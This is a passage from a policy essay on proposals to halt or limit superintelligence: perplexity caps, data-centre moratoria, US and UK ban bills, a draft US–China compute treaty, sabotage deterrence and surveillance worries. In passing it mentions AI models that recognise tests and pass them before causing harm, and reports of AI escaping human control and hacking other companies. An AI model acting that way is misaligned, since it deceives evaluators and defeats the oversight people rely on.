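Engineers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some OpenAI figures from tests on private code that the company kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in perplexity can therefore accompany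 a large change in what a model can do, so the companies would have to set any limit precisely.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures even though competitors can use them to see where it stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks OpenAI for this and says he thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures of intelligence.

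Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, according to The Rupture Brief. The whole difference came from what OpenAI did after pre-training. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic may not be comparable to 0.8 at OpenAI.

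Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability has risen about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially once companies that can no longer lower perplexity put all their effort into other methods.

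Halving the speed of progress would still be worth much more than a 14-day wait. But the remaining progress would come largely from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous path. So a cap on perplexity probably also needs a limit on later training.

Altman and Brockman also don't say where the proposal's first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it, as Constantin points out. Someone who fears a takeover will find that far too weak. A defender of competition may dislike the proposal for a different reason. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* itself credits competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, and an agreement among the leading companies on how good their products may become would weaken that protection. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide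 how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but so far only companies have drafted any terms.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admits that nobody can yet make this documentation as rigorous for AI as it is for aircraft or reactors.

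### Stopping new data centres

Senator Sanders introduced the harshest of these measures in March 2026, six months before he and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would immediately stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. It covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts, enough to supply about 20,000 H100s, and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need.

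The energy secretary could enforce the moratorium with subpoenas and inspections, and nobody would need to look inside a home. Owners could keep running their existing data centres, and people could go on using AI and publishing research. The moratorium would mostly restrict the negative liberty of large companies, builders and landowners.

However, the moratorium is poorly suited to preventing a loss of control over AI. Companies could keep training on the chips they already have, and better methods would let them get more out of those chips. The moratorium would slow AI development, perhaps considerably, but a company close to superintelligence could finish building it in an existing data center.

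The bill would require the commerce secretary to forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands. Few countries, if any, would qualify soon. Citizens of the rest would have to accept an American decision about their AI industry that they had no vote on.

A local ban is easier to defend as self-government because the people who make the rule also live under it. Axios reported that in June 2026 the residents of Monterey Park, California, voted to prohibit data centres permanently, with 86% in favour, and that only another public vote can reverse the ban. But a developer can build in the next town, so a local ban protects a neighbourhood from noise and higher electricity bills without preventing an AI takeover.

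Sanders's moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met all its conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or harming the environment. They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share AI companies' wealth with the public and ensure union jobs at the new sites.

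In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that too much regulation would be far less bad than too little, and that a society which stopped AI would probably start again if the technology was worth having. A restart is plausible after a pause that ends once researchers have solved alignment. It is less plausible under this bill, because Congress could be satisfied that AI was safe and still fail to agree on electricity prices and union contracts.

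## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence and how they would be enforced

A company that couldn't build new data centres could still try to build superintelligence with the chips it already has. People who fear this want governments to forbid superintelligence itself. Legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to do so, and Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, though all of them had to define an offence that nobody has yet committed.

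### What exactly to forbid

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist", but governments have banned weapons at an early stage. Scher and colleagues cite the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for preventing a dangerous new technology. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because AI developers could build something forbidden by accident. They often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas an engineer who designs a laser to blind soldiers knows what it is for.

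The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It doesn't specify which projects the ban would stop. A longer text would probably have lost some of the signatories, who ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But a prosecutor couldn't enforce a ban worded this way, because any company could insist that its next model wasn't superintelligent.

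Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay is more specific. He sees the main danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is extremely capable but does only one job. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and the chatbots of 2023 were general but did little without prompting. Aguirre would allow tools like these and place much stricter rules on systems with all three properties. He would also set hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ operations a second on running a model, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s.

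This rule would leave companies plenty to build, but all three properties are matters of degree. Agents that can finish a day's software work by themselves already have a good deal of each, so a regulator who adopted the rule now might have to withdraw products from the market.

A legislature can instead define superintelligence by what it could do. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal by a British campaign group, refers to systems that can "autonomously compromise national security" and escape human oversight. This definition describes what people fear, but regulators could apply it only by testing a finished model, and some models recognise when they are being tested. A model could therefore pass the tests, and regulators might learn that it was illegal only after it had overthrown the government.

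Training compute is the easiest thing to check, because a developer can calculate it before starting and an inspector can compare the figure with the number of chips. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. The table compares the main thresholds, assuming that each H100 sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a rate Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic.

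| Training compute | Proposed rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring begin | 1 week | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty: limit on further training of existing models | 10 weeks | 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on larger runs | 2 years | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Sanders–Casar bill: temporary pause begins | 20 years | 12 days |
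| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's cap | 2,000 years | 3 years |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 100,000, partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Any fixed threshold will also cover some harmless models and, as methods improve, exclude a growing number of dangerous ones. The American and British bills therefore rely heavily on lists of dangerous abilities.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

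Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* has two parts, and a system that meets either would be illegal. Sanders and Casar's original summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. On the day they announced this, OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The ban might therefore have covered a product that had just gone on sale.

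The bill they introduced seems to set a higher bar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that, to qualify, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That is still well below the usual idea of superintelligence, since a system could qualify by being slightly better than people at just over half of tasks. The second part of the definition covers any system that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it.

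The bill also prohibits six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

A separate pause would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

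The condition for ending the pause is weak because politicians could influence when it is met without presenting any evidence about whether AI is safe. Senators who wanted the pause to continue could refuse to confirm the department's leaders, and a president who wanted it to end could hire quickly and approve lenient rules.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government would dissolve companies that broke it, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Dissolution would be harder for a large company to disregard than California's $1 million fine, which it might treat as a business expense.

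The sponsors argue that companies have failed to honour their own commitments. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes in a press release that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards. The office accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep these promises, although all three had recently acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a partial pause in August, though on terms it set itself. Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders also argues that the public, rather than a few technology executives, should determine humanity's future.

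Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate research, which is enough by itself for the ban to apply, even if people dispute whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates it. Because the ban covers possession, a company apparently couldn't keep such a model even for safety research.

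This criticism is largely right. The sponsors could reply that models which automate AI research are the most likely route to superintelligence, so a ban should cover them. In that case they should tell the public that the bill might remove current products, since in their announcement they spoke of pausing increasingly powerful AI. The department might let a company remove the forbidden traits instead of withdrawing the model, but this would be difficult, because a model that writes excellent code can also help with AI research, and nobody knows how to remove its research ability while keeping its coding ability.

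The objection to punishing recklessness is weaker. If the law punished only people who intended to build superintelligence, a company that built it by accident while trying to improve a product would be innocent, although the sponsors want to prevent exactly such accidents. But courts usually ask whether a defendant ignored a serious risk, and experts disagree enormously about the risk here. An engineer facing 20 years in prison should be able to find out beforehand which experiments are legal, which is possible under a compute threshold but not under a ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence.

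The bill has little chance of passing at present. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, and a ban conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower successor, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Its sponsors would first have to define that term, which, according to Reason, appears once in the present bill without a definition.

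### The British bill

Alex Sobel told Parliament in September that a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The campaign group ControlAI wrote his bill. Its draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by making the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police ineffective. A narrow hacking system might meet this definition, while an AI far cleverer than any human would be legal if it couldn't do such damage.

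Intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence could bring life imprisonment. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the court would normally order the destruction of its model. Good intentions and voluntary safety codes would be no defence.

The draft also covers activities well short of superintelligence. Deliberately automating AI research would carry the same penalties. The government would have to list four dangerous skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. A system counts as having a skill only if it can use it without meaningful human direction, but the list is still very broad. The draft treats work designed to improve a listed skill as helping to develop superintelligence. If a start-up deliberately improved an AI agent that runs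 an online shop well enough to pay for its own servers, it would be improving the agent's ability to acquire money, and the founders could in principle face life in prison.

Enforcement would have some useful limits. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems, but could not enter private homes. The Home Secretary would have to justify required precautions to Parliament and review the justification at least every six months. Emergency orders to stop an activity could last six months at a time, and ministers would have to consider whether a milder measure would work. However, ministers could give such an order to someone who had broken no law.

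The bill is unlikely to pass either. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government refused to support this one but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel's earlier kill-switch amendment may be closer to what ministers would accept, since it would let them order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency without criminalising research.

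Both bills direct their governments to seek an international ban, because a national ban would not work for long on its own. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

### How the draft treaty would limit training

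The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It counts any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a particular project was leading to it. In practice, the compute thresholds would determine what is prohibited.

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an official list. Officials could monitor the run and stop it if the model began to show worrying abilities. Below 10²² FLOP, people could train models without permission.

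Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of these. The treaty wouldn't recall them, but it would forbid using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

Officials could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, including allowing training above the main limit. A company that designs proteins would benefit, but it would have to persuade officials that its model was as narrow as it claimed.

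### Finding the chips

A government could evade these limits by hiding a data centre, so the treaty requires owners to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared site, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would check the reports against sales records from Nvidia and other suppliers. Satellites can spot the largest data centres by their size, heat and power lines. Police could pose as buyers to catch smugglers, and governments could pay people to hand over chips. Scher and colleagues think officials could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult. The treaty gives countries 120 days to register everything above the limit,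 but in an accompanying timetable, clusters of 16 chips take until the second year.

Owners would keep their property, though the owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a bigger site and use it remotely. Large data centres could stay where they were. Chip factories could keep operating as long as inspectors tracked each new chip until it was installed.

Inspectors would then have to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slower cables can prevent large training runs while still letting the chips serve a chatbot. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun a company's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If these checks didn't give them enough confidence, the owner would have to switch the chips off. How widely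 chips would have to be monitored depends largely on how much compute a dangerous model needs.

### Banning some research

Scher and colleagues say restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think a limit on compute would fail without it. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold a year, the same drop would take two years.

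The treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips or ways to manufacture them. Officials would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue working on controlled topics under supervision, but governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal unless it advanced AI's general abilities.

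The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. Courts never settled whether this was constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Most scientists can avoid the subject that nuclear secrecy covers, but a graduate student in machine learning could stumble on a better training method while working on something harmless. The treaty would provide a secure channel for reporting such discoveries.

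American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or who work on related ones. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials could also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier AI. Interviewing several hundred people occasionally is a modest task, but tracking all of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would mean supervising a profession.

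The treaty also relies on insiders to report secret projects. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting, forbid retaliation against them or their families, and offer them asylum and safe travel abroad. These protections are unusually strong, but an engineer who reported a secret military site would still be taking a serious risk.

### From sanctions to military strikes

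Officials who suspected a hidden project could demand access within 24 hours, and each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. For a confirmed violation, officials could require more monitoring, take away chips or call for economic sanctions. Other governments could restrict the offender's assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.

The treaty would allow force as a last resort. A country with credible evidence that someone was about to build superintelligence could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It would not need permission beforehand, and in an emergency it could skip the sanctions. It would have to use no more force than necessary, explain its targets publicly, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not annex territory or use the attack to replace a government. Other members would agree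 not to retaliate.

These rules would also apply to countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. As precedents for attacking a dangerous programme, they cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Those cases are also a reason for caution, because Iran still had a nuclear programme fifteen years after Stuxnet.

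### Who decides, and when it would end

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus and appoint a director-general to run a technical body. The director-general could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the Council's approval. Other countries could propose amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues defend giving the two countries this control on the grounds that they lead in AI, and hope that a small group could respond quickly.

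The Council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected hidden site. This is a serious gap, because either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. To deal with cheating by the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, the proposed treaty would rely mainly on their own spies and the threat of force.

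The treaty has no end date. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions include a long record of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The Council would review the treaty every three years, but relaxing it would take consensus, so either of its two members could block the change even if every other country thought the danger was over.

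A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. Even if the treaty could stop superintelligence, its two leading members might abuse these powers.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They suggest that the United States and China first share information, then notify each other before large training runs, and later adopt binding limits.

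### What people could still do

Portugal is a reasonable example of an ordinary country because it has computers and universities but would have no seat on the Council. The table shows how the full treaty would affect people there.

| Person | Could still do | Could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with one good graphics card | Run any model that fits on it, and train continuously for about a year and a half before needing approval | Join friends in building a private cluster larger than 16 H100s |
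| Academic with 64 H100s | Study medicine, robotics or climate with AI, and train for nearly two days at a time without approval | Keep the cluster in an undeclared laboratory, or publish and teach prohibited training methods |
| AI company | Sell access to existing models, and adapt them within the limits | Train a larger general-purpose model to compete with them |
| Chatbot user | Keep using today's models for work, study or conversation | Get the much more capable models that would otherwise have followed |
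| Patient | Benefit from specialised medical AI, including large models with special permission | Benefit from discoveries that only a more advanced general AI could make |

Most people would notice little at first, but an academic who wanted to run a longer experiment would need an American and a Chinese inspector to come to the laboratory, and either could refuse for reasons that had little to do with safety. The academic might also have to answer the inspectors' questions about past research.

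Portuguese voters would also lose some collective self-determination. They could elect a government that opposed the treaty, but that government couldn't change the rules, and if it withdrew, the country would lose its large clusters. Never joining would be no better, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. But Portugal has no vote now on whether an American or Chinese company builds superintelligence. Under the treaty, foreign governments would decide instead of foreign companies, and those governments would at least have promised to prevent the worst outcome.

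### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Governments might restrain one another without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Suppose the United States seemed close to building a superintelligence. China would fear permanent domination if the project succeeded and a catastrophe if the Americans lost control of it, so it would have strong reasons to interfere. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and eventually bomb the building. The United States could do the same to China. If both governments expected this, neither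 would gain much by racing for superintelligence.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals can already threaten each other in this way. They want governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on how far they would escalate, building large data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to avoid panic. They also want tight controls to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

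This restricts ordinary people's liberty much less than the treaty does. The threat itself gives no government a reason to interview academics or register small clusters. It restrains states and the companies with the largest projects.

Deterrence would be less dependable, however. A government can see a missile launch, but it might not see that a rival's researchers had found a way to build superintelligence with far fewer chips. Governments have not agreed how close to superintelligence is too close, so one side could cross the other's limit without realising it, or attack a harmless project. A successful attack might delay the victim by only a few months if it had backups elsewhere, and the victim might retaliate with missiles.

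The threat of sabotage also works best against a country that tries to pull far ahead. If American and Chinese companies advanced together, their governments might see no reason to attack, even as both sides lost control of their systems. The treaty would ultimately rely on force too, but its limits would apply even if the two countries advanced together, and each would know beforehand which training runs the other would treat as a threat.

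## Whether enforcement must grow into mass surveillance

A treaty that registers clusters of more than 16 H100s leaves almost everyone's computer alone. Critics of a worldwide halt expect that this wouldn't last. Their objection has five premises:

1. A halt must be worldwide, because a single country outside it could build superintelligence.
2. It must be long, because nobody knows how to solve alignment quickly.
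3. The means of building dangerous AI keep getting cheaper, so officials would have to monitor ever smaller computers and, in the end, ordinary people.
4. People with that much power will abuse it.
5. The result could be permanent, and as bad as the AI-dominated future that the halt prevents.

The first three are about what enforcement would require, which depends largely on chips and algorithms. The other two are about how people behave once they have power.

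### Strict law, mass surveillance and unaccountable rule

The word "authoritarian" can refer to any of these, and a country can have one without the others.

A strict law forbids something outright and punishes offenders heavily. Britain has banned almost all private handguns since 1997 and is still a democracy. Mass surveillance means that officials routinely collect information about people they have no reason to suspect. Democracies do some of this too. The United States requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and its National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015. Unaccountable rule means that people can't vote their rulers out or overturn their decisions in court.

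A strict law against building superintelligence takes away some negative liberty. Mass surveillance may leave people free to do everything they did before, but it threatens non-domination because it gives officials power over them. Unaccountable rule destroys both non-domination and collective self-determination.

The 20-year prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill are strict, but they wouldn't by themselves make anyone's laptop less private, and a later Congress could repeal them. A critic who says that a halt leads to tyranny therefore has to show that strict law leads to mass surveillance, and that mass surveillance leads to unaccountable rule.

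### From Bill Joy to the worldwide police state

In 2000, Bill Joy called for giving up some technologies, but he saw that this would be difficult to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, whereas he feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would mostly require knowledge, which small groups could acquire. He wanted verification on an unprecedented scale, and admitted that it would conflict with personal privacy and commercial secrecy.

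Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop all of these technologies, because so many fields contribute to them. He thought even that would probably fail, because the work would continue underground. But he accepted narrower prohibitions, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the worry in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He imagines physicists in the 1930s discovering that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city, and no police force could find them all in time. He hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing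 crimes and cooperating with each other.

To show what prevention might involve, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send encrypted recordings to computers that looked for suspicious behaviour, and officers would check whatever the computers flagged. Bostrom calculated that if this cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output. He was describing an extreme possibility and gave several reasons to fear it.

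In published replies, critics questioned the focus on inventions of this kind. David Manheim, who later defended an AI pause, argued in 2020 that civilisation could become fragile by growing too complex. Cameras worn around people's necks would do little to prevent that. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised research of this kind for treating technological progress as more or less unstoppable. If a society can decline to build a dangerous technology, it may not need to watch everyone who could misuse it.

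In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Peter Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*), applied the argument to AI. He claimed that sustaining an indefinite pause for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. The price of computing has roughly halved every two to three years, so even a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. Better algorithms come from small experiments and published ideas, and governments could stop those only by suppressing what most people consider free speech. He called this conclusion uncertain, and thought a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe.

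Bostrom's imaginary bomb is frightening because its ingredients are in every home. Frontier AI needs very large numbers of chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so for now it is much more like a real nuclear weapon. Matthew Barnett claims that it will gradually become more like the imaginary bomb.

### Whether a halt must be worldwide

Supporters of a halt mostly accept this premise. Scher and colleagues expect even a joint American and Chinese halt to gain only a couple of years, so a longer halt has to bind everyone.

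Matthew Barnett doubted that AI could be restricted in every country without a world government, and compared the problem to the failure to abolish tax havens. Most large governments would like to be rid of tax havens, but they survive because each haven profits from undercutting the rest, and AI would be far more profitable. The comparison is imperfect, since a tax haven needs little more than a law and some accountants, while an AI haven needs thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. Peter Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A country without one would hardly need inspectors. That advantage is shrinking, because the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

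Governments may also have less reason to cheat than they would with taxes. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, illustrated this in a 2026 essay with a race between two countries. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. If your rival is waiting, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you would probably prefer to wait too.

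Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. It is easier to solve than a tax war, in which each country gains by cheating no matter what the others do. But solving it requires leaders to believe in the danger. A leader who thinks the risk is nonsense will rush ahead anyway, and the others would have to use sanctions or force to stop them. This would be coercion between states, possibly on a frightening scale, but it doesn't in itself involve watching ordinary people.

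### Whether a halt must be long

Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, and they also want time to deal with other problems such as mass unemployment.

Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades and thinks it might not have to. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but AI systems could do much of their work, so a lot might get done in a few years. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because AI may already be misaligned by the time it is strong enough to solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would rather use the time to make humans more intelligent, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade.

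Ending a halt safely is also difficult. To take the next step in development, a country would have to show its rivals why its new model was safe, which could mean revealing its most valuable methods to inspectors. The inspectors might pass those methods on, which would help any secret project. Carlsmith considers this a significant barrier, and it gives cautious governments a reason to keep the halt in place.

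So the second premise is plausible but unproven. It matters a great deal, because each additional year allows more time for better methods to weaken the rules.

### How fast the limit would shrink

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, officials would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters at the same rate. The limit would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a single chip after about two and a half.

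The same trend helps anyone who cheats. Carlsmith uses a closely related estimate, that the compute needed halves about every eight months. If the leader stops, a rogue project with 10% of the leader's compute needs a tenfold improvement to catch up, which takes 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. A project with 1% needs about four and a half years.

These estimates may be out of date. They come from a 2024 study that covered only pre-training, in models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two other estimates and finds similar halving times of six to eight months. But newer work often finds faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about tenfold a year, but its individual estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it calls its method quite unreliable.

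*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. Between 2023 and 2025 it fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how Scher averaged the results. He forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

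A commenter on Scher's post objected that a few wastefully trained models, such as Grok 3, had produced the high figure. Scher removed those models and still got 44-fold by one method and 16-fold by the other, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the numbers were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests that such studies use, but also thought threefold was too low.

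At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a rate of only 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. The table shows what the different rates would mean if the limit of 16 H100s is right today and a good graphics card is a fifth as fast as an H100.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit falls to one H100 | Limit falls to one graphics card | Rival with 10% of the compute catches up | Rival with 1% catches up |
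|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 5.9 years | 9.3 years | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 20-fold | 0.9 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, officials would have to worry about gaming computers in less than two years.

### Why the table may be too gloomy

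The treaty's limits deliberately leave a margin for error. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, which is Aguirre's proposed cap. Sixteen H100s would need about 2,000 years to train it. For a single graphics card to do it in one year, the compute needed would have to fall 160,000-fold. That would take about eleven years if it fell threefold a year, and a little over five if it fell tenfold a year. The size of the margin is unknown because nobody knows whether 10²⁷ is the right figure.

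Scher's high figures are also for imitation, which is easier than discovery because a follower can distil a stronger model and knows that the goal is achievable. Under a halt, nobody would have a superintelligence to imitate, so a secret project would have to discover much more for itself. The high figures would still apply to capabilities that already exist, including those of models companies have trained but not released.

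Small projects also benefit less from methods that help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, suggests that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. But a single H100 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in about ten seconds, so this result applies to tiny experiments. A hobbyist's card can perform several hundred thousand times as many in a year. For runs of 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI uses the same study to calculate a gain of 2.23-fold a year, but this figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments and leaves out gains from better data.

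Finally, progress would slow during a halt. Researchers need a lot of compute to test new ideas, and the treaty would take most of it away. The historical rates come from a period when companies were spending billions of dollars to make progress as fast as possible.

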